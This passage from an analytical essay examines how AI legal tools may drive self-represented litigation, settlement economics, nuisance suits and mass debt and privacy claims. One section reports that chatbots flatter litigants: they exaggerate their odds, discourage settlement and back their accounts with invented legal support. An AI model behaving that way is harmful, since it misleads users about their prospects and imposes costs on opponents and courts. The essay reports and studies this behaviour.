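Shah and Levy acknowledge that their evidence is descriptive and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI on filing. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law objects to that inference and argues that the paper overlooks other reasons why people end up in court without a lawyer.

Economic distress may also explain some of the rise in self-represented filings. Household debt in the United States reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, credit-card balances reached $1.28 trillion, and more borrowers fell behind. People who cannot pay their debts get sued, and they cannot afford lawyers. Georgetown Law notes that self-represented filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that they rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the last major recession.

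The federal figures fit this explanation poorly. People sued over debts are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Most credit-card suits cannot be in federal court anyway, because a dispute under state law gets there only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. If hardship were the main cause, the share of fee waivers should also have grown, but it shrank. The rise that starts in 2021 is at first mostly a recovery from the pandemic. In the case-level database, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, then returned to 14.1% in 2022 before rising further. Hardship may still have a smaller role, for example among people who could once pay a lawyer and now pay only the filing fee. The rise after 2008 shows that filings can grow a good deal without chatbots.

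Georgetown Law's explanation fits state courts better. Civil filings there rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes, which include debt collection, drove the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is the reason. It probably was not in 2023, because Pangram flagged 1% of that year's federal complaints in Shah and Levy's sample, and an extra 1.2 million state cases would need far more AI drafting than that. Debt collectors, who sue through lawyers and file in bulk, are a likelier source.

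The most serious rival explanation is that the federal government has cut back enforcement, so people whose cases it once brought might now have to bring their own. According to Georgetown Law, by October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. A court attorney in Minnesota told the *New York Times* that filings from non-prisoners rose 50% from around March 2025, two months after the new administration took office.

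The enforcement cuts can't be the whole explanation, because self-represented filings were already 8,268 above their old average in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the presidential election. But filings rose by another 10,012 in 2025, the largest yearly increase, and in that year the cuts coincided with the rapid spread of AI. Both explanations predict more civil rights and consumer cases, but a frozen Civil Rights Division gives nobody a new reason to sue over a personal injury or a piece of land. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose by 5.2 percentage points in tort cases and 7.2 in real property cases, which points to a cheaper way of suing. Those figures cover the whole period since ChatGPT's release, however, and nobody has yet broken down the 2025 filings by case type to show how much of that year's increase the enforcement cuts account for.

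Georgetown Law also wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints in the detector test as self-represented filings, when the sample includes lawyers' complaints too. The 18% figure would be surprisingly low for self-represented people alone, but it is quite high for a group made up largely of lawyers.

Georgetown Law's last objection is that Shah and Levy, by calling the new cases a burden on the courts, fault people for using the only help they can afford. Docket entries don't measure whether a case deserved to be in court. Cases with lawyers have also become busier, and because there are so many more of them, they still produce more than four in five of the entries that courts receive in a case's first 180 days, on a rough calculation from the shares and averages above. Georgetown Law also argues that outcomes for people without lawyers are improving, since they lose less often and settle more.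 That is partly right, but it leaves out the rise in dismissals. Losses alone fell six points as a share of the cases that ended early, while losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%. Plaintiffs who paid the filing fee account for most of the growth in cases, so neither the added burden nor the blame for it can be attributed mainly to the poor.

### What would show that AI is the cause

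Chatbots became available in every state at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no courts without AI to use as a comparison and can only compare the present with the past. That comparison is fairly strong up to 2024, because the old trend was flat for so long, but weaker in 2025, when so much else changed.

Researchers could use existing data to test whether AI is driving the increase in self-represented filings. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of complaints flagged for signs of AI use ranged from 33.3% in the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, to 14.9% in the Ninth, which includes California. If AI is driving the increase, self-represented filings should have grown more in regions with higher shares, after accounting for local debt, unemployment and the mix of cases. The test would not be conclusive, since regions differ in other ways, but finding no such pattern would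 seriously weaken the AI explanation.

Courts could also ask each self-represented plaintiff, on a short anonymous form, whether they used a chatbot, what for, and what they would have done without it. Some people would misremember or guess, but the answers would still help to separate new claimants from people who dropped their lawyers, and would reveal AI use that detectors miss.

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial. A legal aid office could offer a good AI drafting tool to a random half of the eligible people it has to turn away, then follow both halves through the court records for a year or two. Because the split was random, any difference in how many people sued would be an effect of the tool. People in the other half could still use a chatbot on their own, so the trial would measure the effect of a better tool and some encouragement to use it, and would understate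 the effect of having AI at all. To find out whether the extra cases had merit, experienced lawyers could read each person's story before anyone filed and rate the claim without knowing the person's group.

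## How cheaper litigation changes settlement

Both sides in a lawsuit settle partly to avoid future legal bills, so cheaper legal work weakens that reason to settle. Shah and Levy's federal data show no drop in settlements so far in cases with self-represented parties. Economic theory gives reasons to expect settlements to fall in some disputes and rise in others.

### When a deal is possible

Economists have used the same basic model of settlement since the 1970s. William Landes published it in 1971, and John Gould and Richard Posner developed it during that decade. Shavell (1982), in *Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, compared four ways of dividing the legal costs. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, applies the model to AI.

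A plaintiff who goes to trial expects to receive the award times the chance of winning, minus the cost of the trial, and should accept nothing less. A defendant expects to pay the award times the chance of losing, plus the cost of the trial, and should pay nothing more. These two sums are the ends of the settlement range. The lower end sits below the upper end only if

*(plaintiff's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate of the plaintiff winning) × award ≤ both sides' trial costs added together*

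The left side is the parties' disagreement in dollars, and the right side is what they would save by avoiding trial. They can settle if the saving is at least as large as the disagreement.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 60% while the defendant puts it at 40%. Their estimates of the expected judgment then differ by $20,000.

| Trial cost, plaintiff / defendant | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
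|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 / $15,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 | Any sum in between settles the case |
| $5,000 / $15,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 | Only $55,000 settles it |
| $5,000 / $5,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 | No sum works, and the case goes to trial |

When only the plaintiff's costs fall, the minimum the plaintiff will accept rises, but the maximum the defendant will pay does not change. The settlements that remain possible are therefore the ones that cost the defendant more. If the plaintiff's costs fell below $5,000, no settlement would be possible.

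In the model, if the two sides disagree by 20 points about the odds and a trial costs each of them $15,000, only cases worth more than $150,000 go to trial. If the cost falls to $5,000 a side, the threshold drops to $50,000, so cases worth between those amounts would go to trial instead of settling. A $4,000 wage claim would still settle, because 20 points of $4,000 is $800, which is less than the value of the time the two sides would spend on a hearing. If the parties agree about the odds, they settle as long as a trial costs anything at all.

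AI is unlikely to cut the cost of a full trial by two-thirds for parties with lawyers. In the 2012 survey of car-accident cases, a side's total bill was about $43,000. If AI took over all the work in the opening and pretrial-motion stages and half of discovery, the bill would be about $33,000. Two sides facing $66,000 in joint costs over a $100,000 claim would have to disagree by 66 percentage points about the plaintiff's chance of winning before a trial made financial sense. Self-represented plaintiffs come closer to the last row of the table, since their main burden is their own time.

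Under the English rule, the parties also disagree about who will end up paying the legal costs, which makes settlement harder. In the example, costs of $15,000 a side leave a settlement range of only $48,000 to $52,000. Settlement becomes impossible once costs fall below $12,500 a side, compared with $10,000 under the American rule. Thompson shows that cheaper litigation shrinks the range under both rules. In the example, it shrinks more slowly under the English rule. When costs fall from $15,000 to $5,000 a side, the difference between the most the defendant would pay and the least the plaintiff would accept falls by $16,000, compared with $20,000 under the American rule.

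### Payment for a claim that nobody would take to trial

So far this section has assumed that the plaintiff is willing to go to trial. Under the two conditions for suing in Shavell's *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (2026), the plaintiff must be willing to go to trial and the expected settlement must exceed the costs before trial. A nuisance suit meets only the second condition.

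*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains why a defendant would pay to settle a suit even knowing that the plaintiff would not take it to trial. In its example, a plaintiff demands $1,000 on a claim with a 1% chance of success. Filing costs the plaintiff $25, and taking the case through trial would cost $100 for an expected $10. Defending costs the defendant $200. The plaintiff files and offers to settle for $180. If the defendant ignores the suit, it loses $1,000 by default. If it fights, the plaintiff drops the case, but the defendant has already spent $200, so paying $180 is cheaper.

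The defendant would pay up to the cost of defence or the amount demanded, whichever is smaller. The suit is therefore profitable whenever filing costs less than answering. Suppose a plaintiff has a $50,000 claim that they would never take to trial, and AI cuts the cost of filing from $3,000 to $500 and the cost of answering from $10,000 to $300. The suit was profitable before, but no longer is, because the defendant would now pay at most $300 to settle.

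| Who uses AI | Filing cost | Answering cost, the most the defendant pays | Plaintiff's gain at that sum | Plaintiff's gain at half that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $3,000 | $10,000 | +$7,000 | +$2,000 |
| Plaintiff only | $500 | $10,000 | +$9,500 | +$4,500 |
| Defendant only | $3,000 | $300 | −$2,700 | −$2,850 |
| Both sides | $500 | $300 | −$200 | −$350 |

The last column follows *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, a 1997 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. It points out that Rosenberg and Shavell give the plaintiff all the bargaining power. If the two sides bargain as equals, the payment should be about half the cost of answering, so the suit is profitable only if filing costs less than half as much as answering.

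AI makes nuisance suits more attractive if only plaintiffs use it, but can make them unprofitable if both sides do. Thompson's general result is that the number of such suits rises if filing costs fall faster than defence costs, and falls if defence costs fall faster. If AI merely halved both costs, to $1,500 for filing and $5,000 for defence, the suit would still be profitable, though less so. Nuisance suits end when answering a suit becomes about as cheap as filing one.

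The federal filing fee helps defendants because drafting tools can't reduce it. It accounts for $411 of the $500 in the table. In a small claims court that charges less than $100, or where a judge waives the fee, a defendant who would have to spend $300 to answer could still have reason to settle. The payment would be small, so it would be worth pursuing mainly for someone who can bring many such claims.

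Answering a complaint may also require the defendant to pay for more than one document. Rosenberg and Shavell note that a motion to dismiss is the defendant's only fairly cheap defence, and that a skilled plaintiff can write a complaint that survives it. The defendant then has to gather evidence. A chatbot that could write such complaints would raise the cost of defence and lower the cost of filing. The federal data suggest that chatbots did not do this reliably up to 2025, since judges dismissed complaints with signs of AI drafting more often than other complaints, though later models may do better.

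In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the English rule eliminates nuisance suits because a defendant who fights and wins recovers the $200, and so has no reason to pay a settlement. At those costs, the rule also makes a plaintiff with more than a two-thirds chance of winning more willing to go to trial than under the American rule. Rosenberg and Shavell decline to recommend the rule as a way to stop nuisance suits, because it would change every kind of case.

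### Whether the plaintiff would really go on

Cheaper litigation can also make a plaintiff's threat to go to trial credible, which matters most for people with good claims. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300. A trial would cost this plaintiff $250 for an expected $210, so they would not go to trial either and can get at most the defendant's $200 defence cost, the same as the plaintiff with the 1% claim.

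Suppose AI cuts every cost after filing by 60% for both sides. Before the cut, either claim could settle for at most $200. Defence now costs $80, so the plaintiff with the 1% claim can get at most $80. The plaintiff with the 70% claim would now spend $100 on a trial worth $210, so the defendant has to consider the likely judgment as well as the cost of defence, and would pay up to $290.

Defendants often can't tell whether a plaintiff would go to trial. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk 1987) models this uncertainty. The defendant makes one offer, and the plaintiff accepts it, refuses and goes to trial, or drops the case if the offer is zero. *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation* (Katz 1990) offers a similar explanation, that the defendant pays because the claim might be serious.

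Raising the offer has a cost and a benefit. The defendant pays the extra money to everyone who would have accepted anyway, including the bluffers. In return, a few more serious plaintiffs settle, and each of those settlements saves the cost of a trial. At the best offer, the two balance:

*share of all plaintiffs who accept = joint trial costs × increase in that share per extra dollar offered*

Suppose a trial costs the two sides a combined $30,000, and serious plaintiffs expect to net between nothing and $50,000 at trial, with every amount equally likely. If all plaintiffs were serious, the defendant's best offer would be $30,000, and 40% of them would refuse it and go to trial. If a fifth of plaintiffs are bluffing, the best offer falls to $17,500, and 65% of the serious ones go to trial. If 37.5% or more are bluffing, the defendant does best to offer nothing.

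If cheap filing with chatbots brings in many weak suits, defendants offer less to everyone, and more people with good cases have to go to trial to get what they are owed. Lower trial costs also push offers down. In the illustration, the best offer is zero when a fifth of plaintiffs are bluffing and joint costs are $10,000 instead of $30,000. These figures leave out an opposing effect because they hold the mix of plaintiffs fixed. Cheaper trials would make some bluffers willing to go to trial, which would push offers back up.

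The timing of legal costs also affects whether a threat to sue is credible, because parties pay for a lawsuit in stages. In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, Bebchuk (1996) considers a claim with an expected judgment of $100 and trial costs of $140 a side. The threat would not be credible if the plaintiff had to pay the $140 up front, but it becomes credible if the cost is split into two stages of $70. After the first stage, the plaintiff would continue, because spending another $70 brings an expected $100. At that point the plaintiff would accept $30 to settle and the defendant would pay up to $170. If they settle at the midpoint, the plaintiff receives $100, which justifies spending the first $70. The defendant can foresee this and settles at the start.

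Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object to Bebchuk's assumption that one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at each stage. In real bargaining, a defendant can answer every demand by offering $30, which is all the plaintiff would gain by continuing. The plaintiff then has no way to get more. Since $30 does not cover the first $70 spent, the plaintiff never starts the case. Their argument seems right for a patient company with experienced lawyers, but less so for a defendant who wants to end the case quickly.

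In both versions, the threat fails unless the last stage costs less than the claim is worth. AI has cut costs most in the early, paper-heavy stages, which doesn't help a plaintiff whose lawyer would charge $18,050 for the trial. A self-represented plaintiff who would lose two days' pay is in a much stronger position. Rasmusen, writing about nuisance suits in 1998, adds that a plaintiff who has already paid for legal help, for example by keeping a lawyer on salary, can threaten more convincingly because the next step costs nothing extra. A monthly chatbot subscription gives an individual a similar advantage, provided the person also gives up little by spending time on the case.

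Schwartz and Wickelgren argue that defendants can exploit staged costs better than plaintiffs can. Suppose a claim is worth $200, and the defendant can raise a defence that halves the expected award to $100 but costs each side $140, in two stages of $70. Spending $140 to save $100 isn't worthwhile. But once the first $70 is spent, the defendant would spend another $70 to save $100. The plaintiff would then net only $30 by continuing, so the defendant need offer only $30 to settle. Because reaching that settlement would cost the plaintiff $70, the plaintiff would drop the claim instead.

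If AI cuts the plaintiff's cost to $20 a stage, the plaintiff would net $80 by continuing after the first stage and $60 by suing in the first place. The defendant would then have to pay about $60 to settle a claim that would previously have cost it nothing. Of the effects in these models, this one most clearly favours people with sound claims against better-funded opponents.

*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists six reasons why a suit not worth taking to trial can still produce a payment. One is that new information may arrive during the case and make a trial worthwhile. Cheap filing makes it more attractive for a plaintiff to start a doubtful case and wait for such information.

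### Predictions that help people settle, and chatbots that don't

Cheaper trials lead to more trials only when the parties disagree about the odds, and AI could reduce that disagreement. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models a company that sells predictions of trial outcomes. Either party can buy one and decide whether to show it to the other side. One purchase can inform both sides, because a plaintiff who gets a favourable prediction shows it, and a defendant who knows the plaintiff bought one but hasn't seen it can infer that it was unfavourable.

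In the $100,000 example, the parties were heading for a trial that would cost each side $5,000. If a perfect prediction shows that the plaintiff will win, they settle for $100,000, and if it shows a loss, the plaintiff drops the case. By Gans's formulas, each side would pay up to $5,000 for the prediction, the full cost of the trial it avoids. Parties who already agree about the odds don't buy a prediction, because they can settle without one.

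An imperfect prediction can still help. If each side's legal costs are $5,000, the parties' estimates only need to be within ten points of each other. If a forecast moved the plaintiff's estimate from 60% to 54% and the defendant's from 40% to 46%, any sum from $49,000 to $51,000 would settle the case.

Gans assumes that the prediction is verifiable and that neither side has private information. Neither assumption fits a plaintiff and defendant who consult separate chatbots, because each gets an assessment based on their own account of the facts and has little reason to trust the other's. If both agreed on one model and one file of facts, the result would be closer to Gans's prediction service. Gans mentions that the parties might buy a prediction together but leaves that possibility for future research.

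Chatbots may be widening the gap between the two sides' estimates. *The Economist*, excerpted in beSpacific's *The rise of vibe lawyering*, reports that chatbots often push users towards court, advise them against settling and exaggerate their odds. Antony Sendall, a British employment barrister, told the magazine that a grievance that once took a few sentences now runs to 10 or 12 pages. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how models advise clients over several rounds of conversation, found that models took the client's version of events as given and then assembled legal support for it, some of it invented. This behaviour could explain the complaints.

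Even a little flattery from a chatbot can block a settlement. In the example with costs of $15,000 a side, any sum from $45,000 to $55,000 would have settled the case. If a chatbot persuades the plaintiff that the chance of winning is 75% instead of 60%, the least the plaintiff will accept rises to $60,000, which is more than the defendant will pay, although neither side's costs have changed. Neither the complaints from lawyers nor the benchmark shows how many cases have failed to settle for this reason. Researchers could study the effect by giving people on opposite sides of a mock dispute different chatbots and recording whether they reach a deal.

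### Contracts that leave less to argue about

AI could also reduce litigation by preventing disputes. Thompson's example is a buyer choosing between a new van and a cheaper used one. A detailed contract could make the used van safer to buy by settling in advance who pays if the battery dies. Each extra clause takes lawyers' time, and later clauses cover less likely problems, so people eventually stop adding them and leave courts to fill the gaps. AI makes clauses cheaper to draft, so contracts should cover more problems, and fewer disputes should end up in court.

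The same technology also makes it cheaper to leave a gap in a contract and sue later, so parties have less reason to fill it. Thompson therefore expects more complete contracts and fewer lawsuits in commercial property and large construction projects, where almost any unresolved problem is expensive, but less complete contracts and more lawsuits in mass consumer goods and commodity trading. People injured in accidents usually have no contract with the person who hurt them, so in tort law only the cheaper litigation matters and cases should increase. Thompson sees a benefit in that, because people would challenge bad liability rules more often and courts would replace them sooner.

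These predictions rest on Thompson's simplifying assumption that AI helps contract drafting and litigation about equally. The filing data offer weak support. According to Cohen-Sasson, the self-represented share of federal contract cases rose by 3.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, less than in torts. But the share rose more in real property cases than in torts, and people in real property disputes also usually have written agreements. These figures measure who has a lawyer rather than how many disputes arise, and many of the contracts behind today's lawsuits were written before the tools existed.

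Courts could eventually use AI to fill gaps in contracts too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) proposes safeguards for using model output as evidence in these cases, such as disclosing which tools and data the model could use. If both sides could run the same model and get similar answers, they would have less to disagree about. The article does not analyze how AI gap filling would affect which disputes people litigate, and leaves that for separate work.

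### What defence lawyers report

Evidence from practice suggests that AI has so far lowered costs mainly for plaintiffs. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White, a partner at the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, says that defending a suit by a self-represented person using AI costs about 10% to 15% more than defending a typical employment claim. These plaintiffs demand more to settle, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. One of White's cases has reached an appeals court, and she believes it would have ended by now if the plaintiff had a lawyer.

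In the 2012 survey, a typical employment case cost $88,000 a side through trial, so an extra 10% to 15% would be $8,800 to $13,200. On its own, the extra cost should make settlement easier, since the defendant would pay more to settle. But plaintiffs can cancel this effect if they raise their demands by more than the extra cost is worth to the defendant.

Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw, who defends businesses against disability-access claims, said plaintiffs' lawyers used to choose cases they could win and motions that would help. Her new opponents did not worry about time or money, and some answered her filings within an hour. The settlement model would predict this behavior, because a plaintiff who can file another motion for free has little reason to accept less money to end the case.

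These accounts come from lawyers who represent defendants and earn more when cases run longer. They also cover few cases, as White was defending at least three such suits and Vu's team had handled at least four. The extra 10% to 15% is an impression rather than a measurement. The accounts also don't cover how much defence firms could save by using AI themselves, or whether they would pass the savings on to clients.

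Defendants have difficulty recovering their legal fees afterwards. In a dispute over internet domain names, lawyers at Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent dealing with a self-represented plaintiff's invented citations and bad-faith filings. The judge awarded just over $66,000. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page opening brief made up mostly of old motions. A defendant who expects to recover less than a third of such costs, and perhaps none if the plaintiff can't pay, still has a reason to settle early.

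Defence lawyers nevertheless advise against paying automatically. In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, Mohamed and Curran (2026) tell companies to investigate each claim promptly, settle the ones with merit and resist paying weak ones just to avoid the cost of responding. They warn that such payments invite repeat and copycat filings, often from the same person. They also caution that a polished complaint may be baseless and a rough one may describe a real injury.

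### Why a company may refuse to pay

The advice makes sense for a company that expects many similar claims, even if fighting any single claim costs more than settling it. One reason is that the company can reuse its work. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a defendant facing 1,000 nuisance suits. Preparing the facts common to all of them costs $20,000, and each suit costs another $50, so the average cost of defence is only $70. A plaintiff can then settle for no more than $70 and won't sue if filing costs more than that. AI could reduce the $50, provided the claims are alike. If chatbots produce different facts and legal theories for each plaintiff, the company can reuse less of its work.

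A company can also fight to discourage future plaintiffs. Suppose it receives one nuisance suit a year, which it could settle for $5,000 or fight for $10,000, and it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Settling every suit forever would cost $50,000 in today's money, while fighting every suit that arrives over six years would cost about $47,000. The company therefore saves money by fighting if this stops the suits within six years. The policy pays off sooner when such claims arrive more often.

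Refusing to settle deters lawsuits only if plaintiffs know about the policy. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* argues that lawyers spread the word, because they follow which companies fight, and a lawyer on a contingency fee has good reason to turn down a case that won't settle. Plaintiffs who use AI instead of a lawyer lose that source of information. A first-time plaintiff who drafts a complaint at home may never learn that the company has refused the last fifty demands, and a chatbot without access to court records can't tell them. Companies may therefore have to fight more cases before their reputation has any effect.

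A company that refuses to settle any claim would also turn away people with sound claims, because it can't always tell which claims are sound. Those who can afford to continue will reject an offer of nothing and go to trial, as in Bebchuk's model. AI legal work lets more of them continue, so a company that refuses everyone will lose more often than it would have when most small claimants had to give up. The preliminary investigation that Mohamed and Curran recommend costs money on every claim, but it lets a company refuse only the weak ones.

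## Mass claims by repeat plaintiffs

A company that faces a thousand similar suits can prepare one defence and reuse it, and plaintiffs who file in bulk save money the same way. Suppose working out a legal theory and building the templates costs $50,000, and adding each claim costs $40. A single claim then costs $50,040, but ten thousand claims cost $45 each, so any claim in a batch that size is worth bringing if its expected value is above $45.

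In the United States, a person without a law licence can generally sue only on their own behalf, so a mass plaintiff needs a supply of claims before AI can help. Debt buyers purchase unpaid bills for a fraction of their face value. "Testers" create claims by visiting websites or shops to look for violations of the law. Law firms recruit clients who each have a small claim against the same company.

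### The steps of a mass campaign

| Step | Automated before language models | What AI can now take over | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find targets | Lists of debtors; software that records which trackers a website uses | Reading forums, contracts and privacy policies for possible claims | Real claimants have to agree to sue |
| Match facts to a legal theory | Checks on fixed fields such as dates and balances | Reading medical records, emails and other free text | Deciding whether an untested theory is worth the money |
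| Draft | Templates with names and sums filled in | A different complaint for each claimant | Someone signs, and answers for errors |
| File | Bulk electronic filing | Completing forms and fixing rejected ones | Someone pays the fees |
| Answer replies | Form letters and call centres | Routine questions, first drafts of responses | Hearings, testimony, most bargaining |
| Collect | Payment reminders, bulk requests to take wages | Tracing assets, writing to debtors | Courts, employers and banks carry out the orders |

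Plaintiffs who file in bulk could draft court papers cheaply long before ChatGPT. Debt Collection Lab, a research group that tracks debt suits, describes "robo-signed" affidavits, which are sworn statements by people who probably knew nothing about the debt. Language models therefore save these plaintiffs little on the complaint. They save more on reading messy records and replying to defendants, which used to take staff time for every claim.

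### Debt collection

Creditors and debt buyers filed up to 4.7 million suits in US state courts in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). In the states with data, about half of these cases are for less than $2,000. A few companies file most of the suits, and their share is growing. The ten largest filers brought 28% of Indiana's debt cases in 2019 and 47% in 2024, and in Connecticut their share rose from 64% to 80%. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of 2025 debt suits in four states, nearly five times as many as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). GBH News (2026) reported that Massachusetts courts received 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, over 60% more than two years earlier.

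There is little evidence that AI caused this growth. The National Center for State Courts' *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?* reports that contract cases, which include debt suits, rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil cases did not grow in the same way. The center's researchers suspect AI but have no data on whether any filer used it. The larger rise also came too early, since ChatGPT was available only for the last month of 2022. Diane Robinson of the center told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not drafting debt petitions with AI, but that courts have no way to track it. Household debt also reached record levels in these years, and the pandemic relief that had held suits down ended.

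Very few defendants respond, whatever tools the plaintiffs use. *One-Sided Litigation* (Johnson Raba, 2023) covers 2.2 million California debt cases from 2009 to 2020. Consumers took part in fewer than 10% of them, and creditors won a judgment in 57%. In Los Angeles, defendants answer 6% of debt suits. In Massachusetts, 56% of the 2025 cases ended in default judgments, compared with 20% of all civil cases in the state-court study described earlier.

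Because few defendants respond, cheap defence could matter more here than cheap filing. Suppose a debt buyer sues people for $2,000 each. Each suit costs the buyer $250 in court and delivery fees and $30 for drafting, and the buyer eventually collects 40% of each default judgment. If a defendant answers, the buyer drops the case, because a contested $2,000 claim is not worth paying a lawyer to pursue.

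| | Cost per suit | Defendants who answer | Average profit per suit | Smallest debt worth suing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $280 | 6% | $472 | $745 |
| AI drafts the complaints for $3 | $253 | 6% | $499 | $673 |
| AI helps defendants answer | $280 | 30% | $280 | $1,000 |
| Both | $253 | 30% | $307 | $904 |

Cheap drafting raises the profit by only 6%, because the buyer still pays the fees. If 30% of defendants answered instead of 6%, the profit would fall by 41%, and debts between $745 and $1,000 would no longer be worth suing over. The example exaggerates the effect of answering, since some buyers would continue the suit or settle. But defendants with lawyers are more likely to win outright or settle, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). Part of the reason is probably that people with stronger cases are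 more likely to find a lawyer.

Many of these suits have faults that an answer could expose. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports on law students' review of 188 debt-buyer cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, the court should have refused any judgment, for example because the debt was too old or the buyer had not shown that it owned the debt. In 10%, the judgment was too large, and 32% had errors that the buyer should have corrected before judgment. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, while the students spent 14 minutes. Most of the debts could still be genuine, so an answer would more often bring a smaller judgment or a settlement than a win.

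A chatbot can write an answer demanding proof that the plaintiff owns the debt, but this only helps defendants who know about the suit. Some never receive the papers, and others do not recognise the name of the company that bought their debt. Many states also require a formal written answer, sometimes with a fee of hundreds of dollars. Ignoring the suit is expensive too. Massachusetts, for example, allows 12% interest a year on judgments, so a $2,000 judgment would grow to $4,400 at simple interest after ten years unpaid. Stanford University (2026) has announced trials of ways to help people without lawyers defend themselves, building on its work with the Los Angeles court.

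Courts can also check claims that nobody contests. According to The Journalist's Resource, Connecticut has required better documents from debt buyers since 2011, but researchers who sampled 88 suits from 2021 and 2022 found none that fully complied. The buyer still won most of them by default. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that compares each file with the legal requirements and points the reviewer to the relevant passage. In a test with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Unlike a chatbot for defendants, such a tool helps people who never hear about the case against them.

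### Campaigns for fixed damages

Statutory damages work well for mass claims because plaintiffs don't have to prove individual losses. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against telephone wiretapping, lets a plaintiff claim $5,000 per violation. Plaintiffs now argue that ordinary website trackers violate it. If each visit counts as a violation, a person who visits a site 20 times could claim $100,000.

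National Law Review's *A Flood of CIPA Wiretap Claims Is Hitting Websites Nationwide* (2026), written by lawyers who defend such cases, describes campaigns in which the sender goes through business websites, logs what data each site passes to outside companies and prepares a cover letter, a draft complaint and screenshots of the data transfer. A handful of repeat claimants send most of the letters.

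Disability-access campaigns work similarly. A tester finds that a website does not work with a screen reader, or that a shop has no ramp, and sues under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Private plaintiffs can win only a court order and lawyers' fees under that federal law, so they often add claims under state laws that provide damages.

| Federal suits | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
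| Disability access, all types, January to June | 4,280 | 4,575 | 5,006 |
| Website accessibility, full year | 2,452 | 3,117 | – |
| Cookie banners that allegedly ignore a refusal | 4 (late in the year) | 40 | 49 (to early May) |

The disability figures come from the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, in posts by Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) and in *Federal Court Website Accessibility Lawsuit Filings Bounce Back in 2025*. The cookie-banner count is from Bloomberg Law's *Cookie Banner Privacy Suit Surge Puts Website Operators on Edge* (2026). Federal counts miss many cases. ADA Compliance Pros reports that the software company UsableNet counted 1,919 accessibility suits in state courts in 2025, on top of 3,195 federal ones. Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) reports that UsableNet expects more than 6,000 in total in 2026.

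AI alone does not explain when disability-access suits rose and fell. Federal filings peaked at 11,452 in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Website suits then fell by 14% in 2023 and 13% in 2024, as chatbots spread, and the 2025 total was still a little below that of 2022. Individual law firms seem to matter more. One firm filed 336 of Illinois's 505 access suits in the first half of 2026, and another filed 121 of Minnesota's 124. Vu and colleagues also note that several fairly new plaintiffs' firms have entered the field. These firms may well use AI, but filing counts cannot show whether they do.

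Bloomberg Law's *With Rising CIPA Claims, Here's How to Safeguard Your Business* (2026), by two defence lawyers, says that plaintiffs often ask for less than the claim would cost to fight and that many companies pay, which is how nuisance suits work. Most of these deals are private, so there is no reliable figure for a typical payment. Class actions bring larger sums. For example, a federal judge approved a $3.85 million settlement with the *Los Angeles Times* in June 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* (2026).

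AI could have its largest effect on demand letters that never become lawsuits. If a paralegal on $90 an hour needs two hours to inspect a site and write a tailored demand, each letter costs $180. With payments of $5,000, the campaign breaks even if 3.6% of recipients pay. If an AI agent does the same work for $5, it breaks even at 0.1%. It then makes sense to write to small businesses that hardly ever pay, and each of them has to decide whether to hire a lawyer. Baker Donelson, which defends companies in these cases, roughly estimates in *A Primer on Pixel Litigation* that there were tens of thousands of demand letters and thousands of suits over a recent 18-month period.

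The threat behind these letters is weaker than the figure of $5,000 per violation suggests. California's state courts have mostly rejected the theory that the law's rules on recording telephone numbers cover websites. Federal courts have been more receptive, but several have dismissed cases in which a tester suffered no concrete injury. A business can also run the same scan on its own site and fix the problem before a letter arrives.

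### Mass arbitration

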